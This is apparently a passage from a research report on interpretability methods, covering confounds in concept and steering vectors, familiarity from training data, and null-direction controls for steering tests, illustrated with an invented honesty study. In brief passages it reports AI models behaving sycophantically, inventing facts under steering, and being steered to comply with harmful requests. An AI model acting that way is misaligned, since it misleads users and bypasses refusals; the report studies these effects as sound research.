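Yu and colleagues got more direct evidence from a steering test. They built vectors from aligned questions, 100 on social bias and 300 on safety, and applied them to both aligned and conflict questions in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The correct answer gained more than the wrong one on aligned questions, but the wrong answer gained more on conflict questions. Vectors made to favour correct answers therefore favoured wrong ones when the model already preferred them. But every source question was aligned, so the vectors contained the full likelihood difference, and the test doesn't show that vectors from a balanced set would behave the same way.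 A push that only made the model more confident in its first choice would also produce this pattern.

Their probing results are broader. In four models and on all three kinds of question, correctness probes trained on aligned pairs beat a simple ranking of answers by average log probability, and probes trained on conflict pairs did worse than that ranking. Probes trained only to prefer the likelier of two wrong answers still chose the correct answer to 78% of the science questions in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for the log-probability ranking and 25% for guessing, even though their training included no correct answers. The difference between aligned and conflict training was smaller for mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in free text, where probes reached 79% and 71%, respectively.

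The paper's subtitle, "we are not probing or steering concepts", goes further than these results. They show that labelled answers alone may fail to separate correctness from likelihood, but leave open whether anything specific to correctness remains once the two are separated. Averaging the aligned and conflict vectors would cancel δ and leave m, and steering with m would be a fairer test of the claim. The hypothesis is also about answers to questions, so these experiments provide little evidence about a vector built without competing answers, such as one for honesty built from stories or names.

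### Earlier cases with words and pictures

Researchers ran into the same difficulty with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector learned from the words that appear near it. To measure social bias, they choose seed words for a group, such as "woman" and "mother", and check how close the average of their vectors is to the average for, say, unpleasant words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 papers and tested six published sets for "female" on embeddings trained on book reviews. Romance and history reviews looked about equally negative about women with some sets but clearly different with others, so the choice of seed set could determine the conclusion.

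Some of the seed lists already contained the association they were used to test. One for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so it was bound to lie close to words for women. One of the "female" lists consisted of words such as "nanny" and "socialite", which also convey occupation and class. Seven of the 18 papers reused seed words from earlier work.

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt the analysis without the original code and confirmed most of it, including the large differences between "female" lists. They found that pairs of seed sets with similar meanings gave a less distinct bias direction in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but this pattern was nearly absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews.

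In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared concept activation vectors from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, using the same scene-recognition model and the same 32 concepts. The vectors classified pictures well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

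Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in what they show. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Their explanation is plausible, but without a split-half check on each collection, we can't tell how much of the gap is bias and how much is noise.

### Choosing examples so that the property cancels

A researcher can take five precautions, preferably in this order:

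1. Write down the selection rule before choosing any examples. For honesty, the rule should define the trait, name the list from which the people come and settle what to do with doubtful cases. Antoniak and Mimno ask researchers to publish every seed word with the reasons for it. For one of the papers they surveyed, they could not find the full list.
2. Have a second person apply the rule without seeing the first person's choices, then compare the two vectors, correcting for noise as in the previous section. Two colleagues may still think of the same kind of person, so a random draw from the list is safer.
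3. Match the two sides on surface features such as length, topic and grammatical form. If a feature has to differ within a pair, as answer letters do, rotate it so that each value is equally common on both sides. Matching covers only the features someone thought of. Gao and colleagues' pairs had the same setting and behaviour, and the letter still got in.
4. Vary the contrasting pole. The team could contrast honesty with lying, with tact and with evasiveness, and average the three vectors. A property peculiar to the examples of lying then has only a third of its former weight. A property of the honest examples remains, because they are the same in all three contrasts.
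5. Test on examples that break the shared property, as Gao and colleagues did by reversing the letters. This can reveal a problem that the earlier steps missed.

The invented team can apply the last step to the era problem. It draws new names for four groups, honest and dishonest people from before 1900 and from recent decades, and puts them into its standard sentence. It then scores each activation along the original honesty vector. The average scores, with the lowest set to zero, are:

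| | Before 1900 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Dishonest | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Honesty adds 0.8 to the score and living before 1900 adds 1.2. In a sample with the original mix of eras, the gap between honest and dishonest people would be 0.8 + (2/3 × 1.2) = 1.6, and half of it would come from era. The vector would separate honest from dishonest people well in such a sample. But it gives dishonest historical figures a higher average score than honest recent ones, so if the scores in each group are roughly normal, the AUROC for separating those two groups is below 0.5.

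The team then redoes the matching, building a new vector from three historical pairs and three recent ones, with both people in each pair from the same era. Now p₊ = p₋ = 1/2, so era cancels. When the new vector is scaled to the old one's length, steering with it raises the share of honest replies by 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the old vector.

The team can't yet attribute the 6-point drop to era, because the new pairs also contain different people and a vector built from only six pairs is noisy. It therefore draws ten era-matched sets and ten sets with the original mix of eras from the same list, and repeats the steering test with each. If the matched sets average about 9 points and the others about 15, with little overlap, era is the likely reason for the drop. The remaining 9 points could still partly reflect differences other than honesty. For example, the honest people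 may be more famous than the dishonest ones, and matching them by century does not equalise how much the model has learned about them.

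## Whether familiarity from training explains the result

A model's training data may include a hundred thousand documents about one of the team's public figures and fifty about another. Familiarity, meaning how much the model learned about an exemplar in training, can distort a result in three ways. Famous people may give a stronger signal than ordinary people, so a study of famous people would overstate how well the method works in general. If the people on one side of the contrast are more familiar, the vector partly captures that difference in familiarity. Every name also brings associations, such as an era, a profession or a nationality, that the researcher did not mean to include.

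### Stronger signals from famous exemplars

When the team puts a name into a neutral sentence, the activations can reflect honesty only through what the model remembers about that person. Suppose the difference for a pair contains the honesty direction a multiplied by k, where k is 0 if the model has no idea which of the two people is honest and 1 if it knows perfectly well. With an average value of k̄, the noise ratio from the agreement formula becomes

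r = T / (k̄² |a|²)

If the noise T stays the same, halving k̄ makes r four times as large. The invented team's r would rise from 12 to 48, and the expected agreement between two vectors from six pairs would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. A researcher who tried only famous people would see an agreement of 0.33 and might take it as typical.

The best evidence that frequency in training matters comes from facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as the one from a country to its capital. They used OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J, three models with public training data. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation by a linear map,

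o ≈ W s + b

where s is the activation for the subject (France) at a middle layer and o is the final activation, from which the model predicts the object (Paris). They computed W and b from eight examples by averaging the local slope of the model's computation. They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give a different subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Their main measure, which they call causality, is the share of these edits that worked.

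Merullo and colleagues also counted how often the subject and object of each fact occur together in the training text. In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with these joint counts, 0.66 with counts of the subject alone and 0.59 with counts of the object alone. Average causality passed 0.9 at about 1,000 joint occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Relations that reached the threshold early in OLMo's training already had good linear maps, so the joint count seems to matter more than the stage of training.

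These are correlations across two dozen relations, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. The thresholds also don't mark where a model begins to know a fact. OLMo-7B named the correct constellation for a star 84% of the time, though causality was only 44%, and stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The choice of the eight examples made little difference, and examples the model got wrong worked as well as those it got right. This counts against the idea that better-known examples always give a better result.

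The study concerns relations rather than traits or persons. A relation maps each subject to its own object through a whole matrix, while a trait vector is a single direction that should apply to everyone, so the study doesn't show that a person needs 1,000 mentions to be useful in an honesty vector. But if the same pattern holds for traits, texts that mention a person's honesty matter more than texts that merely mention the person, so those are the texts to count.

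Obscure names may also change the noise, which the calculation above held fixed. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, examined American first names in older models such as BERT and GPT-2. They found that the representations of rarer names changed less from one context to another. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and this self-similarity was as strong as −0.763. They concluded that the models had overfitted rare names to the few contexts they had seen them in. They also claimed that rare names undergo more processing from layer to layer, but Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, reported a bug in that analysis and found no significant correlation after fixing it.

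An obscure name may therefore give nearly the same activation in ten different sentences, even though the model stores almost no information about the person. Splitting sentences about the same person across the two halves of a split-half check will probably inflate the cosine most for obscure names.

### When the model knows one side better

Let f be the logarithm (base 10) of how often a person occurs in the training text, and let b be what a tenfold increase adds to the activation. With f̄₊ and f̄₋ as the averages for the two sides, the difference in means is

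v = a + (f̄₊ − f̄₋) b + e

This is the same problem as the team's mixture of eras. It matters for steering only if the model's behaviour responds to b.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions of this kind in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched sparse autoencoder features for ones active on known entities and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features separated known from unknown entities across all four kinds.

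They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these features on 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, far more often than steering with ten random features did. Steering with the "known" feature made it slightly less likely to decline, and in one example it invented facts about a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

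Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice as long as the activation. Steering with an ordinary concept vector gives a much smaller push along the known–unknown (familiarity) direction. For example, if the whole push is a quarter as long as the activation and the concept vector has a cosine of 0.4 with that direction, the push along it is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 activation lengths, or one twentieth of theirs. A strong effect from a push as large as theirs is poor evidence that one this small has any effect.

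Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same features at values that occur naturally. In questions about known entities, they set the "unknown" feature to its value for a matched unknown entity. This reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference in how often the model declines to answer. The model declined much more often only when they pushed the feature beyond its natural range. The model also answered less accurately when they replaced a well-known entity's common name with a rare alias, and copying in the "known" feature's value from the common name did not restore the accuracy.

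Che and Li then repeated the test with ordinary difference-in-means vectors between known and unknown entities, which are closer to what a careless choice of exemplars would add to an honesty vector. Setting the activation along this direction to its natural value for an unknown entity strongly affected whether Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer, but had only a weak effect in Gemma 2 2B. A difference in fame can therefore change a model's behaviour without extreme steering, but researchers have to check this in the model they are using.

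Familiarity could push the honesty study's result in either direction. If the honest people are better known, the vector may make the model more willing to answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. If the dishonest people are better known, the vector points toward "unknown" and may make the model say "I don't know" more often. A judge would probably mark those replies as honest, and the team would report success.

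### Associations that come with a name

A model associates a famous person's name with many traits. If it has learned that someone was an honest nineteenth-century American president, his name adds his century, country and office to the vector along with his honesty. The team can balance these other traits as it balanced eras, but only if it thinks of them.

Even part of a name can have this effect, so an invented "Donald Marsh" can still have associations for the model. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found that language models associated first names with particular famous people, such as "Donald" with Trump. The models' endings for "Donald is a" differed substantially from those for other names and were often unusually negative. Swapping names in reading-comprehension questions also changed some of the models' answers.

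Wolfe and Caliskan found that first names given mostly to women, and those given mostly to non-white people, were rarer in the training text of the models they studied. If one side of a contrast has more women, the two sides may therefore also differ in name frequency. Matching the sides on only gender or only frequency can leave the other difference in the vector.

### Evidence against a simple effect of familiarity

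If familiar examples give better vectors, texts from a model's own training data should steer it particularly well. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this on refusals. They compared Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data (the example conversations used to turn a base model into an assistant) is public, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but isn't known to have been trained on any of that data.

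They ranked examples by scores that estimate whether a model saw a text in training. From the top of each ranking they took 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers and computed the difference in means between the two groups. Their measure, steerability, is the share of prompts on which at least one tested steering strength flips the model's response. It gives equal weight to making the model comply with harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones.

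| | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked examples | 0.974–0.979 | 0.489–0.885 |
| Random subsets of the same size (average) | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Three datasets from Tülu's training mixture (average) | 0.957 | 0.911 |
| Four outside datasets (average) | 0.891 | 0.821 |

On Tülu, the likely training examples beat the random subsets by only 0.009 to 0.014 in a prompt-by-prompt comparison. For the ranking with the largest gain, the 95% interval ran from −0.001 to 0.029, which includes zero. The random subsets already flipped nearly every prompt, which left little room for improvement. On Llama, the top-ranked examples did worse than random ones. Bodin and colleagues suggest that the selection reduced the separation between refusals and compliant answers. Their scores are also higher for responses that resemble the model's own output, so the scores measure style as well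 as training history.

Comparing whole datasets gives better evidence about familiarity. The datasets from Tülu's training mixture steered Tülu better than the outside ones did, by 0.066, but their advantage was larger, 0.090, in Llama, which had probably not seen them. CoCoNot allows an even closer comparison, because Tülu's developers used some of its rows and left others out. Vectors from the two parts scored 0.924 and 0.928 on Tülu. Apparently the mixture contained good examples, and training on them added little or nothing.

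This doesn't rule out an effect of fame, because seeing one conversation during fine-tuning is different from reading about a person in thousands of documents. A refusal can also be recognized from the text itself, whereas a name doesn't show whether the person is honest.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from Reddit comments and asked 190 people to rate the steered texts from 0 to 7. Disgust and fear had the fewest comments, 881 and 814, but the strongest steering effects. From no steering to the strongest setting, the average rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Surprise had 5,839 comments, but its rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18.

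So a rarer class can give a more effective vector. But Diallo and colleagues counted comments in the set used to build the vectors, and a model may have read a lot about fear even if few of those comments express it. By this report's earlier estimates for synthetic stories, 800 examples would also be enough for a steady direction. And the ratings of surprise were unreliable. For the average of ten raters, reliability was 0.28 for surprise and 0.71 to 0.87 for the other emotions, so surprise may be hard to recognise in a short text.

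### Measuring familiarity

For single words, a researcher can use a public frequency list in place of counts from the training data. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compared such a list with counts from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models, to see how well each predicted people's novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphorical words. The list had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, and the training counts had 0.63, so the list predicted the ratings at least as well.

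Their main finding was that frequency alone predicted novelty ratings better than surprisal in every setting. Researchers had previously explained the ratings by surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to a language model in its context. In the smallest Pythia model, surprisal predicted the ratings best early in training, when its rank correlation with the training-count measure was 0.95. Without this check, a researcher looking only at surprisal could have mistaken an effect of frequency for an effect of context.

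People and places need a different measure, because a word list doesn't count full names. A researcher can search an open training corpus or use Wikipedia page views. Hong, Zhao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.814 between page views and counts in the Pile, a large open corpus, for 525 concepts (*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, 2025). They had removed short articles, very abstract concepts and ambiguous titles such as "Apple", so the correlation would probably be lower on an unfiltered list.

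Frequency is a poor proxy for familiarity in several cases:

- **Shared names.** A count for "John Smith" adds up many people, most of them irrelevant.
- **Different names for one person.** A well-known writer may be obscure under her legal name, as Che and Li's test with aliases suggests.
- **Fame for something else.** A singer with a million mentions may have none that bear on patience.
- **Unknown training data.** An English corpus says little about a model trained heavily on Chinese text, and an old one misses people who became famous recently.

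It is therefore better to ask the model about each person and check the answers. Counting refusals alone is misleading. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that some models in its panel never replied that they didn't know a person and always produced a fluent biography. Its scoring counts a person as recognised only if the biography contains a fact that is true of that person. A lucky guess, such as "politician", can still pass, so the researcher should ask for specific facts. For the honesty study, she should also ask what the person is known for and check whether the answer mentions honesty.

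### Tests and what their results mean

| Test | If the effect remains | If the effect shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Match the two sides on log frequency | A difference in fame does not explain it, though both sides may still be unusually famous | The vector probably contained a known–unknown component |
| Regress the effect on log frequency | A flat line over a wide range counts against familiarity | A slope may come from familiarity or from something that goes with it |
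| Use obscure exemplars | The result extends beyond famous cases | The model may not know these people, or the old vector may have depended on fame |
| Replace names with descriptions of conduct | The effect does not need memories of particular people | The old vector may have relied on such memories |
| Keep the first names and invent the surnames | First names or the wording explain part of it | The effect needed the real people |

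Regression needs a measured effect for each level of frequency. This is easy when every noun has its own vector, but when twelve people share one vector, the researcher has to build many vectors from different sets of people. A slope doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause, because people famous for honesty are often also the most extreme examples of it. The scoring can also produce a slope. If a model names common words such as "apple" whenever it has to guess which concept was injected, it will be right more often about common words without detecting anything.

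A failure with obscure exemplars needs a follow-up test, because a model can't represent someone as honest if it has never heard of her. The researcher can add a sentence about what each person did, such as returning a lost wallet. If the vector from obscure people then works, the model had a usable representation of honesty but lacked information about the people. The sentences in each pair should differ as little as possible, since differences in vocabulary and topic can end up in the vector.

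Descriptions without names remove the problem of fame most completely, but they may define a slightly different concept, because acting honestly in a story is not the same as having a reputation for honesty. If description vectors and name vectors both steer well but have a low noise-corrected cosine, the researcher should report a separate result for each kind of example.

### Fame in the invented study

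The team's era-matched honesty vector raised the share of honest replies by 9 percentage points. Counts from an open corpus show that the dishonest people used to build the vector were more famous than the honest ones, although the team had suspected the reverse. The average of log₁₀ mentions is 4.2 for the honest people (about 16,000 mentions) and 5.0 for the dishonest ones (100,000), perhaps because scandals attract coverage. The vector may therefore partly represent being less well known.

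To test this, the team draws 40 era-matched sets of six pairs from its published list, so that fame varies widely both within and between the sets. It builds a vector from each set, scales all the vectors to the same length and repeats the steering test. Let G be the average log₁₀ mentions of the dishonest people minus that of the honest people, and L the average for all twelve. The fitted line is

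effect in percentage points = 3.2 + 5.0 G + 3.0 (L − 4)

For the original six pairs, G = 0.8 and L = 4.6, so the line predicts an effect of 3.2 + 4.0 + 1.8 = 9.0 points. About 4 of those points are associated with the difference in fame. If both sides were equally famous, the expected effect would be 5 points at the same overall level of fame and 3.2 points for people with about 10,000 mentions. For people with 1,000 mentions, it would be close to zero if the line holds that far down.

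The 40 sets share many people, so they aren't 40 independent results, and the team therefore resamples people instead of sets. The 95% interval for the coefficient of G is 2.5 to 7.5, which is fairly good evidence that a difference in fame inflates the effect. The interval for L is −0.5 to 6.5, which includes zero, so the evidence that honesty vectors work better for famous people is too weak to settle the matter. The team needs more obscure people on its list.

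The team also reads the replies that the judge marked as honest with steering but not without it. Many of them just say "I don't know", which fits steering toward "unknown". But steering with a random vector of the same length might also make the model admit ignorance more often, so the team can't yet attribute even the remaining 5 points to honesty.

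## Null hypotheses and controls for steering

Any disturbance of the model might raise the share of honest replies as much as the honesty vector does. To test this, the team has to steer with null directions, which are built so that they should not represent honesty, and count how often they raise the share by at least as much. Each kind of null direction tests a different rival explanation.

### Four null hypotheses

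| Null hypothesis | Null direction | What it shares with the tested vector |
|---|---|---|
| Any push of this size does this | Random in all dimensions (isotropic) | Strength only |
| Any direction in the model's usual activity does this | Random within the main activation subspace | Strength and the usual range of activity |
| Any vector built this way does this | Sign-randomised | Strength, example texts and method |
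| Any other concept does this | Vector for an unrelated concept | Strength, method and a real contrast |

To draw an isotropic direction, the researcher takes one normally distributed random number per dimension and rescales the result to length 1:

v_iso = z/|z|, with z ~ N(0, I)

In d dimensions, the cosine between a random isotropic direction and any fixed vector has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. Isotropic directions are therefore almost perpendicular to the concept vector, which usually makes them the easiest null to beat.

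For the second null, PCA on the activations gives the k directions along which they vary most. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the null direction is

v_PCA = Ua/|Ua|, with a ~ N(0, I_k)

A sign-randomised direction reuses the differences d_i from the contrast pairs, but a coin toss decides which text in each pair counts as the positive one:

v_sign = (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i, with ε_i = +1 or −1

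An unrelated-concept direction is a difference in means for another concept, such as tall versus short people. It should come from the same sentence and layer as the vector being tested, and from the same number of pairs, because a vector from 500 pairs is much less noisy than one from six.

With five traits, the team can run a stricter version of the last test. They can measure the effect of every vector on every trait and add up the five effects where vector and trait match. If it made no difference which trait a vector came from, all 5! = 120 ways of assigning vectors to traits would be equally likely to give the largest sum, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120. A vector that moves every trait equally doesn't affect the p-value, because every assignment uses each vector once.

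The conclusion can depend on the choice of null. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors, which should make a model perform a particular task, with other directions of equal length. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and four comparison directions had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but three structured directions scored 0.61 to 0.67. A researcher who had tested only the random direction in Qwen would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to the task.

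### Matching the strength of the push

If the null directions perturb the model less than the concept vector does, the concept vector will look more effective for that reason alone. Researchers usually address this by giving all the vectors the same length, but a model is more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identifies "sharp" directions, along which tiny changes can cause large, erratic changes in behaviour. These directions account for only 1 to 5% of the squared length of an ordinary steering vector. Yet in tests on three model families, steering along them moved 53 to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the condition.

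A researcher can instead match how much each direction changes the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over the possible next tokens t

It is zero when p and q are the same. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, average it over neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under test. Here p is the normal distribution and q is the distribution after steering with cv. They call the average κ and adjust c for each direction until κ reaches a fixed value. For small pushes,

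κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the output distribution is to a change in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is four times as large for the concept vector as for a random vector of the same length. At equal lengths, the concept vector changes the output four times as much in KL terms. To match it, the random push has to be twice as long.

With κ fixed, the change in a behaviour score s is

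Δs ≈ √(2κ) (v · ∇s)/√(vᵀFv)

where ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. All vectors now have the same budget, and the test is whether the concept vector uses more of it to change the behaviour.

This match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens. Two directions can change neutral text equally and still disturb the test prompts by different amounts. Neutral prompts may also fail to reveal that a direction is sharp, because sharpness is specific to a particular behaviour. Reporting both matches is worthwhile where possible. If the concept vector beats the null directions under only one of them, the conclusion depends on how strength is defined.

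### Calculating p-values

Let T be the effect of the tested vector and T_b the effect of the b-th of B null directions. The Monte Carlo p-value is

p = (1 + number of T_b ≥ T)/(B + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the tested vector is one more draw and is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. The formula counts the tested vector too, so p can never be zero.

A researcher who tests several nulls has several chances to reject one by luck, and the Holm correction adjusts the p-values for this. With m tests, she sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by m, the second by m − 1 and so on, and raises any result smaller than the one before it to match. She needs the correction if she will report whichever nulls she rejects, but doesn't strictly need it if she will claim specificity only if she rejects every null.

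The more tests a study runs, the more null directions it needs. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions for each of three nulls and a threshold of 0.01. The smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have passed. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had the same problem in a secondary analysis of how language models write stories. With 10,000 resamples for each of 1,300 tests, the smallest possible p-value was 1/10,001, more than twice the first Holm threshold of 0.05/1,300. They noticed this and did not treat the absence of significant results as evidence.

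### Sixty-four sign patterns

With six contrast pairs, there are only 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs, including the original labelling. Even if the original labelling has the largest effect, its one-sided p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016, which passes a threshold of 0.05 but not 0.01. If the team tests all five traits with the Holm correction, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 5/64, or about 0.078, so no trait can pass at 0.05. A seventh pair for each trait would lower that minimum to about 0.039.

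More test prompts would make the measured effect of each pattern more precise, but would not increase the number of patterns beyond 64. Drawing 320 patterns at random would not help either, since about five of them would repeat the original. With so few pairs, the researcher should test all 64 patterns.

If the pairing has no meaning, the team can shuffle the labels among all twelve people instead. There are 924 ways to choose six "honest" people from twelve, so the smallest p-value falls to 1/924. For the era-matched set, the team can shuffle within each era, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 ways. These smaller p-values depend on the stronger assumption that people from different pairs are also interchangeable.

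All these tests rely on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping labels would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. This holds in a randomised experiment because chance assigns the labels, but the team's public figures were not labelled at random. In the original set, era was correlated with honesty, so if era alone steers the model, the original labelling may well rank above most of the other 63, and the test may reject the null even though honesty has no effect. A small p-value is evidence that something correlated with the labels has an effect, which may be era or fame.

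### An audit with 960 null directions

Luo and colleagues applied three of the four nulls to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. The vector was a difference in means at layer 28. Across 128 test items, steering shifted the model's preference between two answers by an average of 4.23. The researchers then drew 320 directions of each kind and matched each one to a κ between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour.

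| Null directions | 95th percentile of effect | Effects of at least 4.23 | Adjusted p | SD of cosine with tested vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.58 | 25% |

The counts give raw p-values of 1/321, 1/321 and 5/321. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest by three, which gives 0.0093, raises the second to the same value and leaves the third at 0.0156. The threshold, fixed in advance, was 0.01, so the average effect was significant against the first two nulls but not the third. With two exceedances in the third group instead of four, it would have been significant against all three.

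The four directions that did better had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the tested vector, so they were hardly independent of it. A quarter of the sign-randomised directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with it, although random signs should remove the concept on average.

The reason is that rescaling undoes part of the cancellation. Let u be the tested vector scaled to length 1. Luo and colleagues define

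A = √(mean of (d_i · u)²) / √(mean of |d_i|²)

which measures how much of a typical single difference lies along the average. The component of a sign-randomised vector along u has a standard deviation equal to the numerator divided by √n. Its length is roughly the denominator divided by √n. The √n cancels, so A approximates the standard deviation of the cosine, and adding pairs doesn't automatically reduce it. In this case A was 0.61 and the measured value 0.58. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, A correlated at 0.98 with the simulated standard deviation, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. All 21 came from two related series of Qwen models.

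A is related to the noise ratio r from the agreement formula. If the noise spreads over many directions,

A ≈ √((1 + r/n)/(1 + r))

The sign-randomisation test can be hardest to pass with the best-chosen examples, because consistent examples have a small r and therefore a large A. When r = 0, all the differences are identical, and every sign-randomised vector points along the concept vector or directly away from it, unless the signs cancel exactly. After rescaling, nearly half of the null directions are the concept vector itself, so p is close to 0.5 however well the concept vector steers.

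Flipped vectors also overlap somewhat with the original when the examples are noisy. With six pairs and r = 12, as in the team's first honesty vector, flipping one pair gives a vector whose cosine with the original is about 0.74. Of the 64 patterns, only the original and the six that flip a single pair have a cosine above 0.5.

Flipping exactly half of the pairs removes most of the overlap, because whatever the differences have in common then cancels. Luo and colleagues used a balanced scheme like this in later tests. But the original labelling has only plus signs, so it is not one of the balanced patterns, and the usual argument for an exact p-value no longer applies directly. For the ordinary, unbalanced version, they recommend publishing the p-value with A and the distribution of cosines, neither of which requires running the model again.

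Luo and colleagues also compared the effect of all 960 directions with their alignment to the tested vector. Directions with a cosine near zero had 29% of the tested vector's effect on average. At a cosine of about 0.3 the share was 73%, and at 0.9 it was 97%. A direction can therefore differ greatly from the tested vector and still produce most of its effect, so having a larger effect than isotropic directions is poor evidence that this particular vector is the one that matters. The averages combine three kinds of null direction and cover only one behaviour at one layer of one model. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main result, although they did not change the verdict.

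### What a failed test could have detected

The full test also required the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects, roughly the fifth percentile, to beat the null directions. That effect was −1.5, and the adjusted p-values were 0.79 or higher for all three nulls. The vector therefore failed the full test, even though it clearly changed the model's answers.

To see what the test could detect, Luo and colleagues built vectors with a known cosine with ∇s. The average effect exceeded the 95th percentile of all three nulls at a cosine of 0.20 but not at 0.15, even though the vectors at 0.15 shifted the preference by 3.94. The real vector's cosine was 0.154. Even under this looser rule, a vector with a large real effect could fail. They did not measure how sensitive the second requirement was, so a failure there is even harder to interpret.

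Another check is a positive control, a vector that obviously works. If it can't pass the test, researchers can't learn anything from another vector's failure. Luo and colleagues tested a vector that makes a model continue English text in French, using 512 items and 999 null directions of each kind. It passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector for less toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. None of the three passes was robust to a small violation of exchangeability (in the usual interpretation of their check, odds of 1.1 to 1 instead of an even chance for which text in a pair gets the plus sign). Switching languages is also an unusually clear-cut behaviour, so passing this control is little evidence that the test can detect subtle ones.

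Some rival explanations call for different test prompts rather than more null directions. For example, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy might just make the model contradict the user. To test this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with the user wrong and one with the user right. Across all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for correcting a mistaken user, but in three it lowered the score when the user was right. Testing only mistaken users would have missed this drop. In the examples used to build the original vector, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes", so part of the effect may be a push toward "No", similar to the push toward answer letters that Gao and colleagues found.

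According to three human raters in the audit, steering made DeepSeek give mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often. The increase in Qwen was 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The language model that Luo and colleagues had chosen as a judge agreed with the raters too poorly to meet the audit's own standard. The honesty team should therefore have people check a sample of its own judge's verdicts, especially on replies that say "I don't know".

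### Random directions can change the outcome

Researchers often treat steering with a random direction as equivalent to no steering. Jung and colleagues tested both. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning a change in relations between characters. They turned the probe's weights into a direction and added it to OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct's activations throughout each story. The control was one random direction perpendicular to the probe direction. Each condition had 100 stories, and a language model labelled the events. The table shows the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points, compared with no steering. Steering strength is in standard deviations of the activations along the probe direction.

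| Strength | Toward social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The 95% intervals for the random direction are −11.2 to −1.9 and −12.9 to −2.7. If the random direction is the baseline, the push away from social events at strength 16 is 17.8 points instead of 24.4, and the push toward them is 23.7 instead of 17.1. The probe direction still has a clear effect both ways. But both figures for the random direction come from the same vector, so they don't show whether a shift of 7 points is typical of random directions. A researcher needs dozens of random directions to estimate the typical shift.

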